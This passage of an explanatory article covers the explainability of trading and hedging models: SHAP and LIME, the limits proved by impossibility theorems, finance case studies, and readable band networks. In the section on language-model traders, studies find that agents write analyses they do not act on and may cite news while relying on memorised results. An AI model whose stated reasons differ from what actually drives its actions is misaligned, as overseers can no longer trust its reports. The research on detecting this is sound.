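*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds SHAP on this rule. The inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. For a hedging agent, v(S) is the position it would take given only the inputs in S. But a policy network needs all its inputs and cannot run on implied volatility alone, so SHAP fills in the missing inputs, usually with values from a reference set of past states, and averages the resulting positions.

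Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It samples states near the current one, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, using only a few of the inputs. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that a second run can give different coefficients because the sampling is random.

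The width of the neighbourhood also matters. An agent that follows the no-transaction band from the earlier example and holds 0.51 of a share does not trade when the share price is 100, because the band there runs from 0.42 to 0.60. If LIME samples share prices within 0.50 of today's, the agent keeps 0.51 every time, and the share price gets a coefficient of zero. If LIME samples prices up to 5 away, the agent often trades and the coefficient is clearly positive. Both formulas are correct within their range, but a trader who saw only the narrow fit would think that the agent ignores the share price and would not expect it to buy after a jump to 105.

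### Two inputs that move together

Filling in missing inputs is harmless when the inputs are unrelated, but a hedging agent's inputs are closely related, since an option's delta rises and falls with the share price. In an extreme example, delta (x₁) and the share price (x₂) always move together. Both are measured as deviations from their averages, so their means are zero, and both equal 1 today. The policy is f = x₁, so it uses delta and ignores the share price.

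SHAP can draw the missing input independently of the known one or conditionally on it. When only x₂ = 1 is known, drawing x₁ independently gives an average position of 0, the mean of x₁. Drawing x₁ conditionally gives a position of 1, because x₁ is always 1 when x₂ is 1.

| Known inputs | Position, independent draw | Position, conditional draw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
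| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two inputs can join in two orders. Under the independent draw, x₁ adds 1 whether it joins first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are 1 and 0. Under the conditional draw, whichever input joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are ½ and ½. Both answers satisfy all of Shapley's properties. The dummy property holds in the conditional case because x₂ adds 1 to the empty group by providing information about x₁.

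Researchers disagree about which version to use. Only the independent version guarantees a zero for an input that the policy never uses. But it also runs the policy on impossible states, such as a share price of 95 with a delta of 0.81, when the option in the running example would have a delta of 0.19 at that price. The network never trained on such states, so its positions there are arbitrary. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional version for this reason, and *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, warns that the independent one can mislead when inputs depend heavily on each other. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the independent version for explaining the model and the conditional one for exploring relationships in the data. That advice is sensible for a trader who wants to know which inputs the agent uses, as long as the trader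 remembers that the independent version's results partly reflect the agent's positions in impossible states.

The reference set also affects the result. If it contains only a state in which x₁ and x₂ already equal 1, both attributions are zero because there is no difference to divide between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that anyone who reports attributions should state them. A SHAP chart is therefore incomplete without its reference set and its rule for missing inputs.

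Retraining can also change an explanation without changing the agent's positions. The policy f = x₂ reads only the share price, yet on real data it takes the same positions as f = x₁, which reads only delta, so training does not favor either. The independent version of SHAP ranks the share price first for f = x₂ and delta first for f = x₁. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model's attributions, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order. Here, a stable and complete ranking must put the same one of these two inputs above the other for both agents, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

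The theorem assumes that retraining can produce both kinds of agent, which for neural networks depends on how training goes. As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models, which produces a tie between the two inputs. The tie describes the training procedure fairly, but the bank trades with only one agent. If implied volatility jumps while the share price stays the same, delta changes, and an agent that uses delta will adjust its hedge while one that uses only the share price will not.

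### Different agents, identical explanations

SHAP and LIME explain an agent using only its outputs on chosen states. Two policies that take the same position in every queried state therefore receive the same explanation, even if they act differently elsewhere. This limit matters more for trust than the choice between versions of SHAP.

The proof follows the method query by query. The method chooses its first state before it receives any output, so it chooses the same state for both policies and gets the same position back. Its record is then the same for both, so its next choice is too, and so on to the last query. The explanation depends only on this record, so it is the same for both policies. If the method chooses states at random, the argument applies to each sequence of random draws.

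For example, policy A always hedges 90% of an option's delta. Policy B does the same when implied volatility is below 40%, but holds no hedge when it is higher. A bank explains both policies with SHAP on a calm day, using reference states from years when implied volatility never reached 40%. SHAP combines that day's inputs with inputs from the reference states, so it never tests either policy above 40%. The two explanations are therefore identical, even though policy B would leave the option unhedged if a crisis pushed implied volatility above 40%.

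The same proof applies to tests. A test on prices from those calm years could not be used to distinguish policy A from policy B. But a tester can choose the states, and a single run with implied volatility at 60% would expose policy B. To choose that run, the tester only needs to suspect that volatility might one day reach 60%, and doesn't need to know the agent's reasons.

Agents that behave identically in practice can receive different explanations. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two inputs are always equal. The independent version of SHAP evaluates the model in states where those inputs differ, which never occur in practice. Changing the model only in those states can therefore change its SHAP values without altering any output on real data. A dishonest supplier could use this to make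 an agent's SHAP chart look harmless.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP attributions are not guaranteed to describe how the agent behaves even close to the state being explained. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is Shapley's efficiency property. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-input functions, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

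A policy with a single input shows why such methods fail. Suppose an agent's position depends only on implied volatility, and is 0.45 today and 0.50 on average over the reference states. Completeness requires the attribution to volatility to equal the difference, −0.05. The attribution would be −0.05 whether a slight rise in volatility led the agent to hold more, less or an unchanged amount, so a trader cannot infer from it that higher volatility means a smaller hedge.

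The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary over an interval around its current value, and some of the reference data lie outside that interval. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Then, for any behaviour near today's state and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and receives that number as its attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues construct such a model by fixing its behaviour near today's state and adjusting it further away until the average gives the chosen number.

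A trader therefore cannot reliably use an attribution alone to distinguish between two hypotheses such as "the position rises with volatility" and "the position falls with volatility". For any decision rule, the guaranteed probabilities of being right when the first is true and when the second is true add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. Some later papers misstate the theorem. Caraker and colleagues, for instance, cite it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

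These guarantees concern the worst model in the class, and a trained hedging agent may be far from the worst. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including credit approvals and images of clothes. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but nobody could have known in advance which ones. None of the datasets involved hedging, so the experiments show only that the problem extends beyond contrived models.

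As a remedy, the paper also proposes changing an input and running the model to see how the output changes. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, enough runs will detect any sensitivity above a chosen size with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes. In an example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such a sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but hedging agents often have only four or five. The tester has to change related inputs together, because a higher implied volatility with an unchanged option price is another impossible state.

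### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues consider whether a person who receives an explanation learns anything about the model beyond its output. The person starts with a class of functions, any of which might be the model. Seeing the model's position today rules out every function that would give a different one. The explanation then rules out every function with a different explanation. It is informative if this second step leaves a simpler class, meaning one whose functions are less able to fit random labels (lower Rademacher complexity). Ruling out a few odd functions is not enough if the remaining ones can fit random labels just as well.

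By this definition, SHAP is not informative if the model might be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values for a state depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for states that share at least one input value with that state. A deep enough tree can give almost any outputs for the remaining states and still produce the same SHAP values. Gradients are not informative if the model might be any differentiable function, because a function can have the required slope at one point and turn sharply right next to it. Günther and colleagues hold that a set of uninformative explanations is also uninformative, so producing more charts does not help.

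Stronger assumptions reverse these results. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth if the sample is large enough, and gradients are informative for functions whose slope is limited and changes slowly. A readable model form is not enough to make SHAP informative, because it remains uninformative for sums of one-input trees of unlimited depth.

How far this applies to a hedging agent depends on what the recipient knows. A policy network has a fixed size, so it can represent only some functions, and a bank that trained its own agent can inspect the weights. A bank that bought the 0.45 agent from a secretive supplier is much closer to the situation in the theorems. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the definition establishes whether an explanation carries some information but doesn't measure how much, so an explanation can qualify as informative and still be of no use to a trader.

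### Explaining a position and explaining a result

Each of these methods explains a single output, but a hedge runs for weeks, and the bank cares about the result at the end. Beechey and colleagues separate three things to explain about an agent: its behaviour (the action it takes), the outcome (the total reward it goes on to collect) and a prediction (an estimate of that reward). They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning often confused the three, and that none explained outcomes.

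Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference between an input's effect on an agent's action and its effect on the outcome with a vehicle that follows the arrows on road signs. At the first junction the arrow points right and the vehicle turns right, so the turn is attributed entirely to the arrow. The arrow's outcome value is zero, however, because both roads lead to the destination and are equally long. At the next junction a wrong turn would take the vehicle off the map. Without the arrow it would choose at random, and its expected reward would drop from 9 to 4, so the arrow has an outcome value of 5. To calculate such values, the researchers hide inputs from the agent in the one state under study, let it act with full information everywhere else, and compare the expected rewards.

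Suppose that one input alone reduces the hedge position from 0.50 to 0.45, and that the two days in the earlier example are equally likely. The input's behaviour value is −0.05. Its outcome value in average profit is zero, because both hedges lose 0.05 a day on average. Under Fathi and Hientzsch's mean-variance cost, the smaller hedge is worse, with an average score of 0.10 against 0.075 for the larger one. A SHAP chart of the position shows only the −0.05, whether the bank measures outcomes by average profit or by mean-variance cost.

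Applying SHAP to the critic's estimates instead would explain only the profit the critic predicts. If that prediction is wrong, the explanation will still describe it faithfully.

Outcome values would be more useful to a bank, but they are hard to obtain. The largest worked example from Beechey and colleagues, a small version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states, is near the limit of exact calculation. They extend the theory to continuous actions, such as hedge positions, but give no worked example of this. Outcome values also require an expected reward, and if that comes from a market simulator, the explanation depends on all of the simulator's assumptions.

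A bank may also want to understand the whole policy or a particular run of trades, and there are other methods for both. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action.

### Lipton's and Rudin's arguments

The doubts about interpretability that Fathi and Hientzsch cite come from Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability for different reasons: to trust a model, to find causes, to know whether the model will work in new conditions, to inform their own decisions or to check for fairness. A SHAP chart can therefore be enough for a developer who wants to know which inputs the agent used today, but not for a risk manager who wants to know whether it will hedge properly in a different market. A simple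 form doesn't guarantee transparency either, because nobody can step through a linear model with thousands of inputs. Lipton also warned that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading.

According to Günther and colleagues, Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019 and called on people to stop using post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". Rudin's main argument concerns high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment. An explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which those are. Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least when the inputs are few and meaningful. When many models fit the data about equally well, some are probably simple.

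Policies A and B show the strength of this position. If policy B were a written rule, anyone could read that it holds nothing above 40% volatility, without having to guess that 60% was worth testing. A hedging agent's inputs are also few and meaningful, as Rudin's argument requires. But Rudin's examples are mostly single decisions about people, while a hedging agent makes a chain of decisions in which each position affects later trading costs. Experiments with readable hedging agents can test whether a short rule hedges as well as a network under those conditions.

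### What explanations can still establish

Under these theorems, explanations can still help find errors. By the dummy property, the independent version of SHAP gives exactly zero to any input the policy never uses. So if an exact calculation gives a nonzero value to the day of the week, the policy must use it. It might do so only in states that can't occur, so the finding calls for a closer look before anyone rejects the agent. A zero value doesn't prove that the policy ignores an input, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

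Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME partly to help people find faults in a model. They report that explanations helped people in experiments decide whether to trust a prediction, choose between models and identify why a classifier should not be trusted. The experiments used classifiers, so they do not establish whether traders can do the same with a hedging agent. The theorems do not contradict these results, since a method without guarantees can still find real faults.

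Developers can also restore some guarantees by restricting the agent. Suppose they build it so that its position never changes by more than 0.02 for each percentage point of implied volatility. If it holds 0.45 at a volatility of 20%, then with other inputs unchanged it must hold between 0.35 and 0.55 at 25%. At 60% the same limit allows a change of 0.80 in either direction, a range too wide to be useful in a crisis. Günther and colleagues note that image classifiers can remain accurate under limits on how sharply their output curves, but such restrictions can do more harm in hedging. In the last hours before maturity, the correct delta can go from near 0 to near 1 on a small move in the share price, and an agent that cannot react quickly will hedge badly then.

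Explanations that cover a whole region do not need such a limit. For models that sort cases into two classes, Günther and colleagues prove that if a rule holds without exception throughout a region that contains some of the data, the rule is informative however complex the model is. A comparable statement about a hedging agent would be that its position stays within 0.10 of delta whenever the share price is between 95 and 105 and implied volatility is between 15% and 25%. A risk manager could use that statement directly, but someone has to prove it, either from the agent's weights or from many runs combined with a limit on how sharply the position can change with price and volatility.

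## Experiments that explain trained pricing, hedging and trading models

Researchers usually explain trained financial models by running SHAP or a similar method and asking whether the result makes sense, which is easier than proving a rule about a whole region. How informative this is depends on what they can check the explanation against. Sometimes they can compare it with the right answer from theory, as in a simulated market without trading costs, or change an input and see whether the output moves as the explanation implies. Without either check, they can only judge whether the explanation sounds plausible.

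### A market where the right hedge is known

Fathi and Hientzsch chose the simplest market they could, so that they would know what a good agent should do. The share starts at 100, drifts upwards by 5% a year and has a constant volatility of 20%. The option is a thirty-day call with a strike of 100, priced each day by the Black-Scholes formula with the same volatility. Both agents are trained to keep the stepwise mean-variance cost low. The trajectory agent learns from whole price paths, as deep hedging does, and has a separate small network for each day. The reinforcement learner has one policy network for all thirty days, with time as an input.

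Without trading costs, the right hedge is very nearly delta, and both agents learned it. On 1,000 new episodes, their hedging results had almost the same distribution as those of the delta hedge. Fathi and Hientzsch then applied SHAP to the reinforcement learner and averaged the absolute value of each input's attribution over many states. Delta had the highest average, as it should, but the test was easy because delta was one of the inputs and the agent only had to copy it.

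When trades cost money, the current holding became the second most important input. Fathi and Hientzsch take this as a sign that the agent had learned a no-transaction band, since following one requires knowing the current holding. On day 15, the delta hedge's trades had a standard deviation of 0.124 shares, compared with 0.094 for the agent's. The delta hedge always traded back to delta, while the agent left itself somewhat over- or under-hedged.

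The ranking alone would not have established this. Suppose a cautious policy moves halfway from yesterday's holding to delta, while a hasty policy overshoots delta by half the distance between them. If both held 0.50 yesterday and delta is now 0.60, the cautious policy moves to 0.55 and the hasty one to 0.65, so the hasty policy trades three times as much. Yet on the same states, yesterday's holding gets the same importance score in both policies, because its weight is +½ in the cautious formula and −½ in the hasty one, and the score ignores the sign. Telling the two kinds of agent apart requires looking at their trades.

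The ranking and the plotted trades are consistent, but they also come from different agents with different transaction costs. The agent in the ranking paid at least 10% of the value of each trade, while the agent in the trade plots paid at least 1%. At 10%, buying half a share priced at 100 incurs a transaction cost of at least 5, more than twice the option's value.

Fathi and Hientzsch also trained both agents without delta as an input. This removes no information, because time and the share price determine delta exactly in this market, but the agents have to infer it. Without trading costs, the trajectory agent still did as well as the delta hedge or better, and the reinforcement learner did worse. With costs of about 1%, both beat the delta hedge, and the trajectory agent again did better than the reinforcement learner.

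Without delta, trading costs changed the order of the trajectory agent's inputs but not the reinforcement learner's. For the trajectory agent, the option price ranked far ahead when trading was free, but the share price moved slightly ahead of it when trading cost money. The reinforcement learner had probably learned to trade differently despite its unchanged ranking, because it beat the delta hedge once trades cost money.

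The trajectory agent's switch may also mean little, because retraining could have caused it. The agent was retrained for each cost level, and the share price and the option price carry nearly the same information here. The theorem of Caraker and colleagues implies that retraining alone can reverse the ranking of two such inputs. Only repeated training runs, each with its own SHAP ranking, could show whether costs caused the switch.

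### What only the performance tests revealed

These rankings did not reveal the agents' main weaknesses. When Fathi and Hientzsch lengthened the option's maturity, the trajectory agent's results became noticeably worse. They suspect its structure is the cause. Each extra trading day adds another network to the chain that training corrections must pass through, whereas the reinforcement learner uses the same network whatever the maturity. A SHAP chart of the longer chain would still divide the importance among the inputs, and it could look sensible even if the hedge was poor.

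When volatility was higher, the results of all three strategies spread out, as expected, but the reinforcement learner's spread out most. Its most common result also moved into profit, which Fathi and Hientzsch attribute to gains on the shares that exceeded the trading costs. A risk manager should be suspicious of that profit, because it may come from a directional bet of the kind Buehler warned about. The simulated share drifts upwards while cash earns nothing, so a hedger who holds too many shares makes money on average. The drift is small, though. An extra tenth of a share would earn only about 0.05 over the option's life, so the bet would have to be large to matter. Running the agent on paths with no drift would settle the question, but the study didn't do this.

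The two agents got different amounts of training, which may explain some of the apparent difference between the two methods. The trajectory agent trained for 100 rounds with 50,000 new paths in each, or five million in all, while the reinforcement learner trained on 5,000 paths.

Fathi and Hientzsch repeated the training from different random starting points. The trajectory agent's learning curves improved steadily, while the reinforcement learner's were noisy but also settled down. They attribute the noise to the reinforcement learner updating after every episode, whereas the trajectory agent averages over 5,000. These results are reassuring, but a learning curve records only an average score. Agents with the same curve can still hold different positions in the same state, and Fathi and Hientzsch do not compare positions or SHAP rankings across the starting points.

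The settings chosen before training mattered more for the reinforcement learner. One of them, the discount factor, sets how much weight later costs receive. At 0.95, a cost thirty days away counts for about a fifth as much as an immediate one. Fathi and Hientzsch tried four values between 0.95 and 0.999. The trajectory agent's results varied no more than chance would explain, but the reinforcement learner's distribution changed shape as the factor approached one. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction during training, had only a modest effect on the reinforcement learner.

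The tests of network size are the most interesting for anyone who would prefer a readable agent. Larger networks gave the trajectory agent better scores and less variable hedging results, but made its training noisier. Size hardly mattered for the reinforcement learner. Fathi and Hientzsch tried policies ranging from a linear formula to a five-layer network and found similar learning curves and similarly shaped results. A linear formula can simply copy delta, which helps explain why it did about as well as a deep network in this market.

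Fathi and Hientzsch acknowledge that the training paths, test paths and option prices behind all these results come from the same Black-Scholes simulator. Implied volatility never moves in that simulator, so the good reason for holding 0.45 instead of 0.50 doesn't apply. Such an experiment can catch an agent that fails under ideal conditions and can test an explanation against a known answer, but passing it shows only that the agent hedged well in one artificial market.

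### Explaining a network that calibrates the Heston model

Banks also use neural networks to calibrate pricing models, which means finding the parameters that reproduce market option prices. *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (Brigo, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains two such networks for the Heston model, which Buehler and colleagues also used to generate their training paths. Neither network hedges, but the case is useful because specialists understand the Heston model well enough to predict which option prices should matter for which parameter.

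Each network takes 88 implied volatilities, for eight maturities from 0.1 to 2 years and eleven strikes from 0.5 to 1.5 times the share price. It outputs the five Heston parameters: the initial variance, its long-run level, the speed at which it returns to that level, the volatility of the variance, and the correlation between the variance and the share price. Brigo and colleagues generated 10,000 examples from the Heston model, trained on 8,500 and tested on the rest. One network is fully connected, so every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The other is convolutional, which means it scans its input for local patterns, and this design is popular for images.

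Brigo and colleagues compared LIME and Shapley values with two methods that work backwards through the network. DeepLIFT compares the network's output with its output for a reference input, and passes the difference back through the layers to the inputs. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) does much the same with every reference value set to zero. For each method, they averaged the size of the attributions over the 1,500 test cases to find which of the 88 volatilities mattered most.

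| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
| DeepLIFT | Short maturities, extreme strikes | Very high and very low strikes |
| LRP | Very high and very low strikes | High strikes |
| Shapley values | Short maturities, various strikes | Strikes near the share price, various maturities |

The methods contradict each other on the convolutional network. DeepLIFT and LRP pick out options with strikes far from the share price, while Shapley values pick out those with strikes close to it. The agreement between DeepLIFT and LRP is weak evidence that they are right, because LRP is a special case of DeepLIFT.

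Brigo and colleagues prefer Shapley values because the results match what specialists expect. For example, the initial variance should depend on options with short maturities and strikes near the share price. The Shapley values identified exactly those options for the fully connected network, but also included options with long maturities for the convolutional network. The volatility of the variance should depend on options with strikes far from the share price. The fully connected network relied on these, while the convolutional network relied mainly on options with strikes near the share price. Brigo and colleagues conclude that Shapley values can help a developer choose between designs, and they favour the fully connected network.

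The choice was probably right, but the test errors already supported it. On the test cases, the fully connected network missed the initial variance by 1.07% on average and the convolutional network by 6.47%. The explanation revealed no fault that the test had missed, but it did give a possible reason for the difference, which is useful to a developer trying to fix the weaker network.

It is also somewhat circular to use expectations to pick the explanation method and then use that method to pick the network. A faithful explanation of a badly trained network ought to look wrong. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Brigo and colleagues transformed the fully connected network's inputs to remove correlations but left the convolutional network's inputs correlated. Shapley values are most ambiguous when inputs are correlated, so the tidier chart may be partly due to how the data were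 prepared.

Disagreement of this kind is common outside finance. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues ran six explanation methods on models for four real datasets. The methods often disagreed about the same prediction, and the data scientists they surveyed often resolved such disagreements with rules of thumb. The Heston case is unusually favourable because the explanations can be checked against theory. A bank that gets three different charts for its hedging agent has no such check, at least in the markets where it would want to use the agent. Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose.

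### A portfolio agent and a plausible story

In *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy*, de la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024) judged their explanations of a trading agent only by plausibility. The agent divides money among cash and five shares (Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony). Its 20 inputs are each share's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices. They trained it with PPO on prices from 2015 to 2017 and explained its decisions over a trading period from 2017 to 2018.

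De la Rica Escudero and colleagues applied SHAP, LIME and a general measure of feature importance. Apple's prices mattered most overall, especially its closing price. The most important of the four daily prices varied from share to share, from which they infer that an agent should have all four. A simpler reading is that a share's four prices on a given day are nearly equal, so their ranking is close to arbitrary.

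In one LIME example, the agent put 0.16 of the portfolio into Adobe. The chart shows Visa and Alibaba prices raising that weight and Apple prices lowering it. But an equal split among five shares and cash would give each 0.167, so the agent chose almost exactly the weight it would have chosen with no information, and the chart still attributed that weight to specific prices.

To show how the charts could help, de la Rica Escudero and colleagues imagine an investor who is puzzled that Alibaba's opening price raised the weight of Apple. The investor then remembers good news about Alibaba that lifted technology shares, and trusts the agent more. The story is believable, but the agent received only prices. If the chart had shown the opposite effect, an investor could have explained that too, for example by money moving from one technology share to another.

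The study tested none of the explanations. It did not check whether SHAP and LIME agreed on the same decision, or change Alibaba's price to see whether Apple's portfolio weight moved as the chart implied. It left studies with real investors to future work. It concluded that these methods can explain such an agent, but it showed only that they produce output when applied to one.

In an earlier study, described by de la Rica Escudero and colleagues, Guan and Liu (2021) used a linear model, fitted with hindsight, as a reference for which inputs should matter to a portfolio agent. A counterfactual explanation would be a more direct check, because anyone can test it. It identifies what would have to change in the input for the agent to act differently, and making that change shows whether it is right. According to Saulières, such methods are under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

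### Language models that state their own reasons

A trader might prefer an agent that can explain why it holds a given position. Some trading systems now use large language models, which read news and prices and write out an analysis before they trade. *TradingAgents* (2024), which describes a team of such models with different roles, presents this as a great advantage over other deep learning methods. Each decision comes with its reasoning in plain language, which supposedly lets traders understand and debug the system.

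But the written reasoning is also an output of the model, and it can be fluent and sensible yet unrelated to the trade. Researchers have begun to test for this. The simplest test compares what an agent writes with what it then does.

In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) tested whether agents managing a portfolio of US shares act on their own stated analysis. They ran five language models over a year of historical data, with realistic trading costs and no access to later information, and also ran agents for four weeks on live prices with simulated money. The agents' allocations systematically failed to follow their analysis, with a gap of 0.30 on the researchers' scale in the historical test and 0.23 in the live one. A language model from outside the test judged part of the agents' coherence, and a second judge from another model family supported the result. Qu and Chen suggest that a model trained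 on text learns to describe a strategy without learning to act on it.

A mismatch between an agent's written analysis and its trade is stronger evidence than a match. If an agent writes that a share looks weak and then buys more of it, the analysis cannot be the reason for the purchase. When the two match, the agent may still have chosen the trade for other reasons and written the analysis to fit. Returns do not separate these cases either. Qu and Chen found that the agent with the best decision process did not have the best risk-adjusted return.

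*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in a laboratory market with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The agents drove up a price bubble and described themselves as trend followers, which fitted their forecasts well. When prices levelled off, the agents kept writing optimistically, but their numerical forecasts began to fall, and the market then declined further. Their stated reasons were least reliable around turning points, when a risk manager would most want to read them.

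To find out what causes a decision, a researcher has to intervene in it, for example by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), which is not about finance, an agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change. Its answer was almost identical to its original one, with a similarity score of 0.97, so the stated reasoning had little effect on it. Longer reasoning was not necessarily more faithful, and on general knowledge questions, answers tended to change less when the reasoning was longer. The agent in the climate example still reached the correct answer, but a trading agent that ignores its own analysis in the same way might be relying on something much less dependable.

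Researchers can also alter the evidence. *Profit Mirage* (2025) replaces the good news in Nvidia's May 2022 earnings results with disappointing news and leaves the share's price history unchanged. In a second case, it reverses five days of rising prices for Tesla and keeps the news. An agent that trades on the evidence should respond to these changes, but one that memorized in training what the share did next may not, and it can still cite the news as its reason. Such memorization is a serious problem in historical tests. Qu and Chen cite *Profit Mirage* as showing that most of the apparent outperformance of such agents disappears once researchers remove leaked information.

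*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment that tracks both the forecasts a language model makes from news articles and the reasoning it gives for them. For each of 354 questions, the researchers remove one article at a time and compare the new forecast and reasoning with the originals. They also repeat the unaltered questions to measure how much both vary by chance. The worrying cases are those where the forecast moves by more than 0.05 but the reasoning stays the same, because the removed article influenced the forecast in a way the reasoning did not show. The same procedure would work for a trading agent if the researchers tracked its position instead of a forecast.

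Some evaluations look only at the text of an agent's explanations. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a second language model labels whether each explanation refers to the agent's current positions, past prices or news. The labels record what the agent mentions, which may not be what it uses. A more informative experiment in the same paper delayed the agents' trades. Performance systematically got worse, so the trades did depend on current market conditions. That rules out random guessing but does not confirm any particular reason for a trade.

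An explanation can accurately reflect a model's reasoning and still get the facts wrong. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that models recommending shares retrieved inconsistent data, misread financial figures and made arithmetic mistakes, all in convincing prose. Models can also attribute motives to investors that nobody has expressed. In *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026), language models explained the trades of individual investors, and human raters scored the explanations. One model attributed sales of Walmart and Microsoft shares to profit-taking after a rise, though nothing in the records established that motive.

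### Looking inside the model

If a model's account of itself is unreliable, one can try to examine its computation directly. Mechanistic interpretability aims to work out which parts of a network do what. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) discussed its use in financial services. Tatsat and Shater, two quants at Barclays, followed with *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), which gave small demonstrations on GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models but did not test a trading agent.

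In their first experiment, they gave GPT-2 an unfinished sentence saying that, with good earnings, a company's stock price "will likely", and read off the model's prediction for the next word at each layer. The early layers scored "fall" above "rise". From about the fifth layer "rise" scored higher, and its lead was largest near the final layer. With a sentence about recession risk, the later layers gave increasingly high scores to words such as "fall" and "decline".

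This shows where in the network the answer forms, but not which parts produce it. To find those parts, Tatsat and Shater ran the model on pairs of sentences, one intact and one corrupted, and copied individual internal values from the intact run into the corrupted one. If copying a value restores the right answer, the part of the network it came from matters for the task. The most influential parts were in the eighth and tenth layers, and some in the ninth worked against the right answer.

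Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder. A language model stores many more concepts than it has units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. The list for the smaller Gemma model has 16,384 features, and feature 471 appears to represent credit risk.

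A researcher can then turn a feature up and see how the output changes. Tatsat and Shater asked the model to sort financial statements into five grades, from very negative to very positive, with and without extra activation of feature 471. The extra activation raised the number of very positive statements the model identified correctly from 654 to 953, and accuracy improved in every grade. This is better evidence than a SHAP chart of the same model would be, because they intervened on the feature and the output changed. It does not prove that the feature's label, "credit risk", is exactly right, and Tatsat and Shater warn that strong steering can have side effects.

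In another experiment, closer to trading, Tatsat and Shater fed the features that were active on news headlines into a small decision tree to predict whether a share would rise or fall. Among the most important features were financial terms, ticker symbols and place names, which they call intuitive. The place names could equally be a sign that the tree has picked up a chance pattern in the sample. An explanation like this helps a tester see what to check, but only a test on later headlines would show whether the pattern holds.

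Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that nobody can trace a large model's circuits by hand, that automated tools are immature, and that finance has no benchmark for checking whether such interpretations are correct. Finding the responsible part of a network does not always show how a quantity such as volatility affects the final decision, so they recommend combining these methods with conventional ones such as SHAP. These methods also need access to the model's internal values, which a bank may not have if it rents its language model from a supplier.

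## Hedging agents designed to be readable

A bank can avoid relying on after-the-fact explanations by using an agent whose structure a person can read, as Rudin urged. Researchers have tried this by making the network output a no-transaction band, by basing each trade on a stored list of market states, and by replacing the network with decision trees. They report that these agents hedge about as well as deep hedging or better, but they tested them only on simulated prices. Each design still has a part that is hard to read.

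### A network that outputs a band

The band network of Imaki and colleagues receives the time left, the volatility and the share price relative to the strike. It outputs how far the band extends below and above the Black-Scholes delta. The network doesn't need yesterday's holding, because the fixed rule that moves the position to the nearest edge of the band accounts for it.

If the band runs from 0.42 to 0.60 and the agent holds 0.51, a trader can see why it doesn't trade. The trader can also plot the band's edges against the share price. But the trader can't see why the lower edge is at 0.42 rather than 0.38, because a network with four layers of 32 units computes the edges.

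Imaki and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary deep hedging network and with Whalley and Wilmott's formula, on a thirty-day call at 22 levels of trading cost. The table gives the extra amount a dealer would have to charge because of trading costs, scaled to a share price of 100.

| Trading cost | Band network | Ordinary network | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
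| 0.12% | 0.056 | 0.068 | 0.077 |
| 0.67% | 0.057 | 0.177 | 0.276 |

The band network's figure stops rising at a transaction cost of about 0.15%, because from that point the network has learned not to hedge at all. A trader could see this in a plot of the band, but the cause is the risk measure. Imaki and colleagues set both the share price and the risk aversion to 1, which makes their hedger a hundred times less risk-averse than the one in the running example. At a cost of 0.1%, the formula gives their hedger a half-width of 0.42, compared with 0.09 in the running example.

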